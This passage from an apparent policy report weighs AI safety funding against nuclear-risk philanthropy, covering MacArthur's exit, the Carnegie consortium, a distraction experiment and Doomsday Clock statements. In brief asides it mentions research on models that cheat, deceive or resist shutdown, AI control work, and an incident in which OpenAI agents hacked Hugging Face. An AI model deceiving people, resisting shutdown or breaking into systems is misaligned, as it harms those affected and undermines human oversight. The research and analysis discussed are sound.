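Growth in the danger could not by itself make up for all this money, because Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which can rise at most tenfold. The rest would have to come from tractability, which has probably improved a great deal. The machines that researchers worried about in 2015 did not exist, but researchers can now run experiments on models that cheat, deceive people or resist shutdown. Nobody has measured how much more a dollar achieves as a result.

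Even if AI risk is far less neglected than it was in 2015, it may still be the best use of a funder's money. That depends on whether the next dollar would do more good against AI risk than against something else.

Comparing AI with nuclear war gives a rough test of whether AI risk is still neglected. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) guesses that nuclear security received about $30 million a year from philanthropists. On Ord's figures, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. If the two risks are equally tractable, the next dollar is better spent on AI until spending on it reaches $3 billion a year. The money expected for AI risk in 2026 is a little over half of that.

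The Persuasion Tournament superforecasters' figures for extinction imply that AI is only about five times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, so the threshold is about $150 million. AI safety funding passed it by 2025. With $1.8 billion going to AI safety, someone who accepted the superforecasters' 0.074 percent for nuclear weapons would have to put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 4.4 percent to be indifferent between funding work on the two risks. That is somewhat above the 3 percent that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. AI progress has since surprised most forecasters, so 4.4 percent is not an extreme view today, but it is no longer safe to assume that AI is the more neglected of the two relative to its risk.

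The test leaves out government spending on both risks. Governments have long funded efforts to prevent nuclear war and have recently begun to fund AI safety.

### How governments and companies took up the subject

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. That was about $125 million, roughly the combined spending of all the funders, companies and universities in the 2023 estimate, although the taskforce also had duties other than preventing catastrophes. In May, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, joined the heads of the leading companies in signing the statement on extinction risk. Government ministers and professors could now discuss the subject without seeming eccentric. In November, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments signed the declaration on AI safety that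 Ord welcomed.

The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. By the unofficial count, it had about 75 people working on AI safety in 2025, the European AI Office had 50, and the American institute had 10. Together they had more than four times as many people as the whole field could have paid for in 2015. But ten people is a small number for the country where most of the leading companies are based, and GovAI says expertise in government bodies is usually "uncomfortably scarce".

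Safety teams at AI companies have grown too. At the end of 2016, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, while OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. A few years later, the estimates were 5 to 20 people each at DeepMind and OpenAI, and 10 to 40 at Anthropic. These figures are outsiders' guesses, and safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product development.

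In late 2026, companies also began to let outside evaluators work inside them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organizations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Ten years earlier, no outside group had the staff to do this work.

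Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly 50 times what the entire field spent in 2015. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after first speaking with the founder.

Many researchers now work on AI safety without the field's old funders, which is perhaps the best sign that the subject is mainstream. An automated count of papers at the three main machine learning conferences found nine on AI safety in 2019, 48 in 2022, and 999 at the first two conferences of 2026. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent to 8.3 percent. In 2019, five of the nine came from a known safety organization or had support from one of the field's funders. In 2026, only about 150 of the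 954 papers with available full text did. The count used a language model to identify papers from their titles and abstracts, and many of the papers are about everyday problems like users tricking a chatbot. Even so, computer scientists no longer need a university center to persuade them that AI safety is a real subject.

### FHI's rule: build a field, then hand it over

FHI had a habit of building up overlooked topics and handing them over once the field was established, which can serve as a rule for AI risk. According to Sandberg, the institute accepted that it should leave many worthy topics to others and work where its "marginal benefit was greatest". In 2016 it wrote on its website that it pursued questions that were critically important for humanity's future and "unduly neglected", and that it had some idea how to answer.

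AI safety as a whole no longer clearly meets the second condition. When FHI's AI governance team became independent in 2021, the field probably had fewer than 400 people. If the field was ready to stand on its own then, a broad center that still does general AI safety research in 2026 should have a good reason for doing so. Sandberg also warns that organizations can lose their mission and keep using resources that would do more good elsewhere.

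However, the rule doesn't specify how large a field must be to count as established. Unlike human enhancement when FHI gave it up, AI doesn't seem likely to become less important in the coming years, so a center that hands over its AI work has to believe that other organizations will do it at least as well.

There is some evidence that AI risk has become less neglected. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* is based on conversations in early 2024 with more than 25 people, mostly senior managers and researchers. It concludes that especially neglected work has become harder to find, so people should give more weight to their own motivation when choosing what to work on. On this view, a nuclear specialist at a broad center has less reason to retrain in AI than a few years ago.

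In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) thinks extra work on alignment might be less useful now that more people are doing it. Alignment has also turned out to be more promising than some people expected, since language models understand human wishes reasonably well. But a model that understands what people want may still do something else, and Hutchinson wrote this in May, two months before OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

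Coefficient Giving's experience also suggests that the field still has useful projects to fund. It expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to save its resources for the most important. This shows that the next AI project has some value, but not that it is better than the next project on pandemics.

### Spending on capabilities

Many people who still consider AI safety neglected compare it with the effort to make AI more capable. In the overview's estimates, safety researchers made up about 1 percent of the staff at DeepMind and OpenAI, and between 6 and 24 percent at Anthropic, which was then much smaller. OpenAI had raised more than $11 billion from investors and Anthropic more than $7 billion. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* adds that companies' incentives don't necessarily favor work on the most serious risks.

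The gap between spending on capabilities and spending on safety shows that companies could afford much more safety work, but not how much good an extra dollar from a donor would do. Spending on capabilities affects the value of that dollar mainly by making AI more dangerous or bringing the danger closer, which makes the problem more important. Counting the same spending again as evidence of neglect would exaggerate the case for donating.

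For some kinds of work, though, the comparison is right. Suppose it costs $10 million to test one advanced model, and companies go from building two a year to building twenty. A testing budget that grows from $20 million to $200 million still pays for only one test per model, so testing is as neglected as it was. Research on general methods is different, because if someone found a reliable way to stop models from deceiving people, companies could use it on twenty models almost as easily as on two.

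The comparison also leaves out safety work that companies do for commercial reasons. Training models on human feedback makes them safer in some ways and also makes them better products, so companies would pay for it even if nobody worried about extinction. They have much less reason to pay for work that delays a product or that protects people from the company itself.

The size of the gap between safety and capabilities research matters little in practice to a broad center. A center with ten researchers can't change it, so it has to look for particular work that others have missed.

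### Which parts are still neglected

The conference papers suggest that the growth has been very uneven across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are about interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and 457 are about training models to behave well. Only 34 are about models that scheme or deceive, and only nine are about AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm.

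These numbers probably make work on loss of control look more neglected than it is. Much of the field's work never goes to a conference, and Coefficient Giving is paying for a large expansion of Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control. Many of the field's largest funders and organizations still worry most about loss of control. Some methods for preventing it may lack researchers, but the problem gets more support than almost any other existential risk.

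The case for neglect is stronger for the danger that AI could let a few people seize or keep extreme power. In a reply to Hutchinson, the philosopher William MacAskill guessed that effective altruists and the AI safety community give AI safety 10 to 100 times as much money and labor as they give this problem. If the true ratio is 30 and the two problems are equally tractable, the next dollar would be better spent on concentration of power as long as it is more than a thirtieth as important as AI safety.

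MacAskill also asked people at a conference on existential security in February 2026 where they would send a very capable person who could work on anything. They ranked concentration of power first, AI systems that seek power second, and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical.

The claim that concentration of power is neglected is hard to check because people mean different things by the term. *New 80k problem profile* explains that some worry about the head of an AI company taking over the world, and others about a head of state doing so. Others worry that economic forces will give a few people control without anyone planning it. Political scientists, historians and competition lawyers have long studied related problems, but a count of AI safety researchers would leave out most of these people.

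Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm AI does, the most neglected of the defenses against AI risk. They expect powerful models to remain widely available, so making one company's model safe would not stop someone from misusing another's, and society needs other defenses besides alignment. They have an interest in the claim, since they made it while announcing a nonprofit that will study resilience. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) reach a similar conclusion about critical infrastructure in the United States in *Load-Bearing*, arguing that AI is becoming part of its core operations faster than people can guard against the risks.

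AI resilience may soon receive more money. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for helping society withstand the effects of AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists AI resilience as only one of the foundation's four areas, along with life sciences, economic impact and support for communities, so it may not receive the full amount. If it did, it would soon be one of the best-funded problems in the field. The foundation had made about $130 million in grants by mid-2026 and plans to give away $1 billion this year across all four areas.

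Woollaston heard from more than 50 experts, who could not agree on what "AI resilience" means. To a company's backup team, it means restoring files that an AI agent has deleted. A country could spend billions on backup services and still be unable to keep water running after a large attack on the power grid. Resilience to catastrophes may therefore stay neglected even if spending on anything labeled resilience rises sharply.

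### What a broad center can still add

AI laboratories can study models that nobody else has seen, and governments can pass laws. A specialist nonprofit has more AI experts than most broad existential-risk centers can hire. In 2025, GovAI trained 74 people in its three-month fellowships alone. It studied subjects as different as data center costs in the United Arab Emirates and the productivity of lawyers who use AI. By the unofficial count, CSER has three people working on AI, and a fourth would add less than 0.1 percent to the field's workforce.

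A broad center also cannot claim as its own every subject where AI overlaps with another risk, because GovAI already has a team that estimates how AI could contribute to epidemics.

The specialists have little reason to ask whether their own money would do more good elsewhere. METR's staff, for example, have to decide which model to test next, not whether nuclear security deserves half of their budget. A broad center can make such comparisons and update them when funding changes. The estimates behind them are so poor that a careful annual count of spending on each risk would be useful to every funder in the field.

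Broad centers also employ people who understand what AI might damage. A specialist in food crises can work out how long a city could feed its people if AI agents disabled its ports, and a historian of dictatorships may know which institutions have kept leaders from seizing power. These specialists need help from people who understand AI, but not necessarily from a large AI team.

A university center can also criticize an AI company without relying on that company for access. But the center is less independent if it relies on the same donor as everyone else. Among the conference papers on AI safety, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, while only ten credit the next most common charitable funder. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* suggests that $1 billion in an independent foundation might be worth several times as much as $1 billion more for Open Philanthropy.

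Before a broad center fills an AI post, it could ask whether GovAI, METR or a government institute would hire the same person to do the same work. If so, leaving the work to them would be consistent with FHI's rule. Those organizations are less likely to hire someone to study how a country would feed itself after an AI-enabled attack, or to compare the value of preventing that attack with that of preventing a nuclear war.

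## Has AI displaced work on other risks? The evidence from nuclear war

AI seems to have had little to do with the sharp fall in philanthropic funding for nuclear policy, although the fall came in the years when AI safety began to attract serious money. Nuclear war is a good test case for displacement because its funders keep yearly records and its largest donor explained publicly why it left. There is less evidence on whether AI has drawn people away from nuclear work, and it is somewhat less reassuring. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI has drawn public attention away from nuclear war.

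### What would count

AI displaces nuclear work if it draws away money, people or attention that would otherwise have stayed. A fall in nuclear work's share of funding does not show this. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on nuclear policy and $10 million on AI, then finds a new donor and raises its AI budget to $90 million. Nuclear policy's share drops from 50 percent to 10 percent, but its funding is unchanged. If the funder instead moves $5 million from nuclear policy to AI, the share drops only to 25 percent, but nuclear policy loses half its money.

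A fall in total nuclear funding does not by itself show that AI displaced it, because a funder may leave for unrelated reasons. It helps to know when the funder left, where the money went and how the funder explained the decision. Displacement is hardest to detect when a foundation would have started a nuclear program but chose AI instead, because that choice does not appear in the records of nuclear grants.

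### The funding record

The main source is the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database that an association of peace funders runs with the data nonprofit Candid. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists the map's yearly totals for nuclear grants.

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $45.9 million | $72.9 million | $83.7 million | $49.8 million | $33.5 million | $27.2 million |

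Funding fell by two-thirds in three years. Most of the drop came by 2020, before the MacArthur Foundation announced its exit from the field and about two years before ChatGPT's release. Some of the drop may be an artifact of the data. If the Map counts a multi-year grant in the year of the award, a few large grants could explain much of the peak, and the 2021 figure may have been incomplete when it was copied.

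People usually quote a different fall, from about $50 million a year to $30 million, and attribute it to MacArthur. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used the Map to estimate total nuclear funding at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* got the $30 million figure by subtracting MacArthur's share from that total, which leaves $32 million, and rounding.

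The $47 million figure is roughly an average over 2014 to 2020, a period that includes the peak. By 2020 the total had already fallen to $33.5 million, with MacArthur still in the field. If MacArthur gave its usual $15 million that year, everyone else gave only $18.5 million. This would also explain why one grantee quoted MacArthur as estimating that it supplied 45 percent of the field's money, since $15 million is about 45 percent of $33.5 million but only 32 percent of $47 million. The commonly quoted figures may therefore overstate both how much funding was left after MacArthur's exit and how much of the decline the exit caused.

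Nuclear policy received less than 1 percent of peace and security funding in 2021, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger*. A peace funder who loses interest in nuclear weapons can move the money to many other causes in the same field instead of to AI.

### Why MacArthur left

In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation made nuclear risk one of its four "big bets", large programs with a time limit. It had spent $100 million on the program by 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. MacArthur wanted countries to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that fuel nuclear weapons, and to eliminate their stockpiles. Its grants were meant to help stabilize the system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025, so that an agreement on these materials would be possible by 2030.

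Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, reviewed the program for MacArthur after it had made 228 grants to 88 organizations. They found that grantees had kept unofficial talks between rival governments going, and had contributed to the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and to an American decision to study whether naval submarines could run on low-enriched uranium. But they found no evidence that the treaty system was becoming stable enough for the later steps. Several agreements had collapsed or were under strain, and the Trump administration doubted the value of multilateral agreements.

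MacArthur concluded that it had no "line of sight" to its goal and announced its exit in early 2021. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, describe how hard it was for the program's staff to tell longtime partners. A last round of about $30 million went to new voices in the field, research challenging nuclear deterrence, the connections between nuclear energy and climate change, and a few core organizations. The MacArthur Foundation announced the last 14 grants in *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* before the program ended in 2023.

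The review explains why MacArthur gave up this bet, but not why it didn't fund a different approach to nuclear risk. A grantee attributed the decision to turnover at the foundation. A new president was reviewing its priorities, its lead nuclear officer had just left for another foundation, and nobody senior remained to argue for the program. The grantee also thought the board's knowledge of nuclear issues had been fading since the end of the Cold War.

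Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist whose work MacArthur had supported, thought the foundation had set itself the wrong test. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argues that large problems like nuclear war need constant management, and that every year without a nuclear war is a success. He writes that the foundation's new leadership had decided to bet on ending homelessness, which he says will also persist. He named climate change and social justice as the subjects MacArthur now preferred.

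Neither MacArthur's explanations nor Krepon's mention AI. The foundation funded some AI work, including $1 million over two years for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, in 2021. But that is little next to the nuclear program, and it went to a critic of the existential-risk field. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* gives the nuclear bet's final total as $130.2 million, compared with $458.7 million for climate change, and reports that all four bets are ending. If another cause displaced nuclear risk at MacArthur, AI is one of the less likely candidates.

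### The money that didn't come, and the money that did

Toma expected only a small gap in the field's total funding. Longview Philanthropy had said it would give about $10 million a year to nuclear security, which would have left a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023. But she warned that the total alone was misleading, because MacArthur had supported several organizations with few other major donors. Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who had led nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation. But the program was counting on money from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in late 2022, leaving Longview with only about $500,000 to spend on nuclear policy in 2023.

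The Future Fund was a major new source of money for AI safety and was about to become one for nuclear policy, but a bankruptcy, rather than a preference for AI, prevented this. Open Philanthropy could have replaced the money, but it raised its standard for grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. That decision and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's apparent shift from nuclear war to AI may be the closest the funding record comes to showing that AI crowded out nuclear work. The Open Philanthropy case is still weak, because it didn't take a grant away from anyone and, without AI, might have spent the money on biosecurity.

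Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced a new joint fund of up to $10.2 million over two years. Carnegie promised up to $4 million, and Founders Pledge, Longview, the foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor were to provide the rest. The Global Challenges Foundation joined in January 2026.

The resulting grants are easy to count twice. In January 2026 Carnegie announced $8.2 million in grants to 20 organizations, but eight of these grants, worth about $3 million, were its contributions to the consortium's first round. The table includes an earlier set of Carnegie grants on how new technology affects nuclear risk. The last column counts only grants whose descriptions are specifically about AI's effect on nuclear policy or operations.

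| Announcement | Grants | Total | Specifically about AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carnegie, October 2025 | 7 | $3.2 million | $0.5 million |
| Carnegie, January 2026 | 20 | $8.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Consortium, January 2026 | 12 | $5.4 million | none |
| All, without double counting | 31 | $13.9 million | $0.9 million |

The two AI grants make up about 6 percent of the money. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) includes a grant to the Arms Control Association and its partners to develop safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. Carnegie's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) includes one for a program that teaches nuclear specialists and AI specialists about each other's subjects. Adding every grant on "emerging technologies" would raise the share to a little under a quarter. The rest goes to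 long-standing arms control subjects, such as estimating China's stocks of bomb material and holding unofficial talks between Americans and Russians.

AI work could displace other nuclear work within these budgets, since a dollar spent on AI in early warning can't also pay for research on China's arsenal. Toma warned in 2022 that MacArthur's exit would force the remaining funders to choose between new threats and existing ones. But AI may also bring in money. Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, said the consortium hoped to attract funders who worry about existential threats and new technologies, and Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* now gives particular attention to AI's effect on nuclear risk. Longview and Founders Pledge also support work on AI safety, so some of the people rebuilding nuclear philanthropy come from the same circles that prioritized AI.

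Donors have not yet rebuilt funding for work on nuclear risk. The consortium's $10.2 million comes to about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Carnegie was already the field's largest private funder, so some of its contribution may not be new money. In Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), Robichaud said that people might look back on this as the time the field revived. A revival will depend on whether the donors stay. The consortium opened a second funding round in 2026, with up to $1 million for each project, according to Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*.

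### How much philanthropy matters

All these sums are very small compared with what governments spend. Toma contrasts the field's tens of millions with the $63.4 billion the US government spends each year, but much of that pays for the weapons themselves. A fairer comparison would count only spending that helps prevent nuclear war, which 80,000 Hours has guessed is between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. A commenter on an online forum used that range to get an average of about $4 billion, and pointed out that total spending would fall by only about 1 percent if all nuclear philanthropy disappeared.

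How much good the next dollar does depends on which spending is counted. If its value is inversely proportional to total spending, losing MacArthur's $15 million raises that value by 47 percent when only philanthropy is counted, but by about 0.4 percent when all spending is. On the second view, nuclear risk did not become noticeably more neglected when MacArthur left, and a funder who already preferred AI had no new reason to switch to nuclear risk.

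Public and private money often pay for different things, which weakens the objection. A government is unlikely to pay anyone to lobby against its own weapons policy, and it can't easily run the unofficial talks in which former officials of rival states test ideas that serving diplomats can't yet discuss. According to Founders Pledge, philanthropists give just $1 million to $4 million a year to such talks involving the United States. One foundation's decision can therefore make a large difference to this kind of work, whatever the Pentagon spends. This affects how much the loss matters, but not whether AI caused it.

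### People

Nobody seems to count nuclear policy specialists each year or record where they go when they leave. Toma predicted with "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. Even if it did, the cause would be job losses. A nuclear analyst who is laid off and then joins an AI institute did not leave the field because of AI, although AI may make the analyst less likely to return.

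The nuclear field currently seems to lack money more than people. *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026) reports that nearly 500 applicants competed for 12 grants. Longview says the promising proposals totaled more than $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8% of that amount. In AI safety, by contrast, Coefficient Giving sees more good projects than people to run them. If a nuclear researcher moves to AI, someone else can probably fill the post, although a person who has spent twenty years building trust with Russian officials would be harder to replace.

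AI could have a larger effect on people who have not yet chosen a field. When 80,000 Hours turned its attention to AGI in 2025, the reader who objected also feared that promising people would find it harder to get into other areas. The staff member who replied said that nuclear and biological work remained very important, and that 80,000 Hours had tried the year before to update its articles on both. The staff member added that it also wanted to help specialists in these fields understand how their work might change if AGI arrived early. Neither gave any numbers. The most useful figure would be how many readers took jobs in nuclear policy before and after the change, but 80,000 Hours does not seem to have published it.

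The ERA fellowship in Cambridge is a clearer case of displacement. It dropped nuclear weapons when its organizers narrowed it to AI, so some places that might have gone to young nuclear researchers went to AI researchers instead. The numbers are small, though, since the 2023 program had only 31 fellows across all subjects.

Fellowships within the nuclear field have held up better. The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, which prepares young people for careers in nuclear and international security, received one of MacArthur's last grants and then $320,000 from Carnegie in 2026. Another MacArthur grantee proposed using its final award to endow a nuclear policy fellowship. People also move from AI to nuclear work. Matthew Gentzel, who manages Longview's nuclear fund with Robichaud, was previously a policy researcher with OpenAI. The existential-risk community has probably steered some newcomers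 from nuclear war to AI, but there is little sign that the older nuclear institutions have lost much of their staff to AI, and they mostly recruit from outside that community.

### Attention

Most of the argument about attention concerns AI's present harms rather than other existential risks. Since 2023 critics have complained that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

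Each participant saw either no news or five short news items on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

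| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction stories made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely. The only result that favors the critics is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger Study 3, the change was small and in the opposite direction. With 69 hypotheses across the three studies, one isolated result could easily be chance.

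An informal analysis of Google searches supports the same conclusion. When more people searched for AI's existential risk, fewer searched for copyright but more searched for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

The experiments can't show whether AI has displaced attention to nuclear war. Worry about one danger of AI may make people more alert to its other dangers, since they all involve the same technology, but there is less reason to expect it to make people more alert to nuclear war. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could rate all of them as serious, whereas an editor with one front page or a foundation with one budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction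 in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and institutional agendas an open question.

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing people the same stories and asking how worried they were about nuclear war, or by having them divide a fixed budget between the two risks. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other societal issues were. Their article doesn't report the answers, but they have published their data, so others could check whether nuclear war was on the list and, if so, whether the stories changed how important participants thought it was.

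## The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists: adding climate and AI to nuclear war

The ERA fellowship and the Legal Priorities Project began by covering several risks and then narrowed to AI. By contrast, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which publishes the Doomsday Clock, began with nuclear weapons in 1945 and later added climate change, biology and AI. The annual statements explaining the Clock suggest that AI has displaced little of its nuclear work. The nuclear share of the statement has halved since 2007, but biology has gained more of that space than AI.

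### From nuclear weapons to AI

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to its latest Clock statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The first issue, in December 1945, was six black-and-white pages. In a 2020 press release, the Bulletin recalled that its founders compared modern science to Pandora's Box and expected more dangers to follow the bomb. They therefore had a reason to cover other technologies from the start, even though nuclear weapons were then the only technology that could destroy civilization.

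The Clock first appeared on the magazine's cover in 1947, with midnight standing for catastrophe. In a 2023 essay for the Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, described how climate change came to affect the Clock's setting. Contributors were warning about damage to the atmosphere by the early 1960s, and a 1978 cover story gave an "unqualified yes" to the question of whether humans were warming the Earth. But the Bulletin set the Clock by nuclear risk alone for almost three more decades. In January 2007 its directors moved the Clock from seven minutes to midnight to five. They ​included climate change for the first time, as Brumfiel (2007) reported in *Doomsday draws two minutes closer*.

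*5 minutes to midnight* (2007), the Bulletin's first attempt to add climate change to its warnings about nuclear war, contained a serious mistake. The directors warned that unchecked emissions would warm the world by 2.8°C by 2100 and raise the oceans by about 80 feet. A rise that large would take many centuries. That year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a rise of less than two feet by the 2090s. An organization that adds a subject before it has the specialists may lose credibility on its old subject too. By 2015, several climate scientists sat on the board that set the Clock.

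The Bulletin took up biology and AI more gradually. In 2008 the MacArthur Foundation described a grant to the Bulletin as support for information on nuclear weapons, nuclear energy, climate change and bioterrorism. *Three Minutes and Counting* (Eden, Rosner and colleagues, 2015), that year's Clock statement, had a short section on new technologies that discussed Ebola and cyberattacks and included one sentence on AI. The mission statement in the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report* lists nuclear risk, climate change and "disruptive technologies, including biosecurity and artificial intelligence".

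### How the board sets the Clock

A Science and Security Board sets the Clock every year after consulting a Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) describes the setting as the time humanity has left to avert a global catastrophe, but the setting is not a forecast. The statements give no probability of catastrophe and no formula for turning evidence into seconds, so the move from 89 seconds to 85 in January 2026 doesn't mean that the risk rose by 4 or 5 percent.

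The board also considers how well governments are managing the dangers, so the Clock can move even if nobody builds another warhead. The board's statement, Mecklin's *Closer than Ever* (2020), explains that it moved the Clock 20 seconds closer to midnight partly because leaders were dismantling the treaties and institutions that had kept nuclear and climate risk in check.

Eugene Rabinowitch, a co-founder of the Bulletin, wrote that the Clock should reflect "basic changes in the level of continuous danger" rather than the ups and downs of international politics. The one-second move in 2025 is hard to reconcile with that purpose. The board meant it to signal that any further step toward catastrophe was extremely dangerous, so the Clock is now closer to an annual public warning than to a measurement.

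Nobody can score the Clock the way the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term forecasts in its tournament. Kennette Benedict, then the Bulletin's executive director, acknowledged to the Associated Press (2015) that the group had been warning of nuclear disaster since 1947 and that it had not happened. The warnings could still have been right, since a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war would leave almost even odds of getting through 70 years without one. For the same reason, the Clock's history can't show whether the board judges AI well.

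### What the statements cover

The table shows how many paragraphs in five Clock statements are mainly about each of four subjects. It excludes the lists of recommendations and any paragraph that mixes several subjects or covers something else, such as space weapons. Nuclear power counts as nuclear, and AI-designed pathogens count as biology. The last column gives the nuclear share of the paragraphs counted.

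| Statement | Nuclear | Climate | Biology | AI | Nuclear share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| 2015 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 61% |
| 2020 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2023 (main statement only) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 2026 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 32% |

The nuclear share fell by more than half between 2007 and 2026, but the number of nuclear paragraphs fell only from 15 to 13. The 2026 statement covers each subject twice, first in a summary and then in depth. Without the summary, it has 11 nuclear paragraphs, so the nuclear warning has become somewhat shorter.

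AI accounts for little of the fall in the nuclear share. About half had come by 2020, when AI had only one paragraph. From 2020 to 2026, AI grew from one paragraph to six, but nuclear weapons gained four. Biology gained ten, partly because of cuts to American public health programs and partly because of "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Mirror life might spread unchecked because immune systems and predators could not stop it.

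Some of the growth in AI coverage also comes from relabeling. The 2020 statement had five paragraphs on information warfare, including one on deepfakes, which the table leaves out. In 2026 the board discussed much of the same problem as an effect of AI.

Counting words gives a similar result. The main part of the 2026 statement, excluding the detailed sections, has about 320 words on nuclear weapons, 222 on biology, 206 on climate change and 127 on AI. AI's share is 15 percent by either method.

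The 2023 statement suggests that a broad organization can return to its original subject when it needs to. In the Bulletin's *A time of unprecedented danger* (2023), the board moved the Clock to 90 seconds to midnight, mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The main statement does not mention AI, although ChatGPT had come out two months earlier. Six of the eight paragraphs counted (75 percent) are about nuclear danger, but this share is not strictly comparable with the others because the count leaves out the detailed sections, which would have added material on other subjects.

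The recommendations are better evidence that nuclear weapons have become less prominent. All ten in 2007 were about nuclear weapons, materials or power, even though the directors called climate change nearly as dire as nuclear weapons. Of the four in 2026, one is about nuclear arsenals and another is for the United States, Russia and China to discuss military AI, particularly in nuclear command. The third is about renewable energy, and the fourth is about preventing mirror life and AI-designed biological weapons.

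The annual statement is only one document, and no one seems to have counted the Bulletin's articles by subject. The Bulletin's website could have shifted toward AI while the statement stayed broad.

### What the board says about AI

The 2026 setting of 85 seconds is the closest the Clock has ever been to midnight. The board cited AI as one reason among many, along with three conflicts involving nuclear powers, record levels of carbon dioxide and the approaching end of New START.

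Most of what the board wrote about AI concerns its effect on other dangers. AI might help someone design a pathogen that people have no defense against. It might also flood the public with false information and make it harder for governments to agree on anything. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the detailed section on the subject, cites the head of US Strategic Command, who said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons but that AI might become part of the systems that advise on it. The board thinks that relying too heavily on a system nobody can inspect would be dangerous even if a human makes the final decision.

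The board also criticized the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety. But it did not discuss an AI system escaping human control, the danger that most worries much of the existential-risk field. Six months after the statement came out, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a concrete case the board could consider in its next statement.

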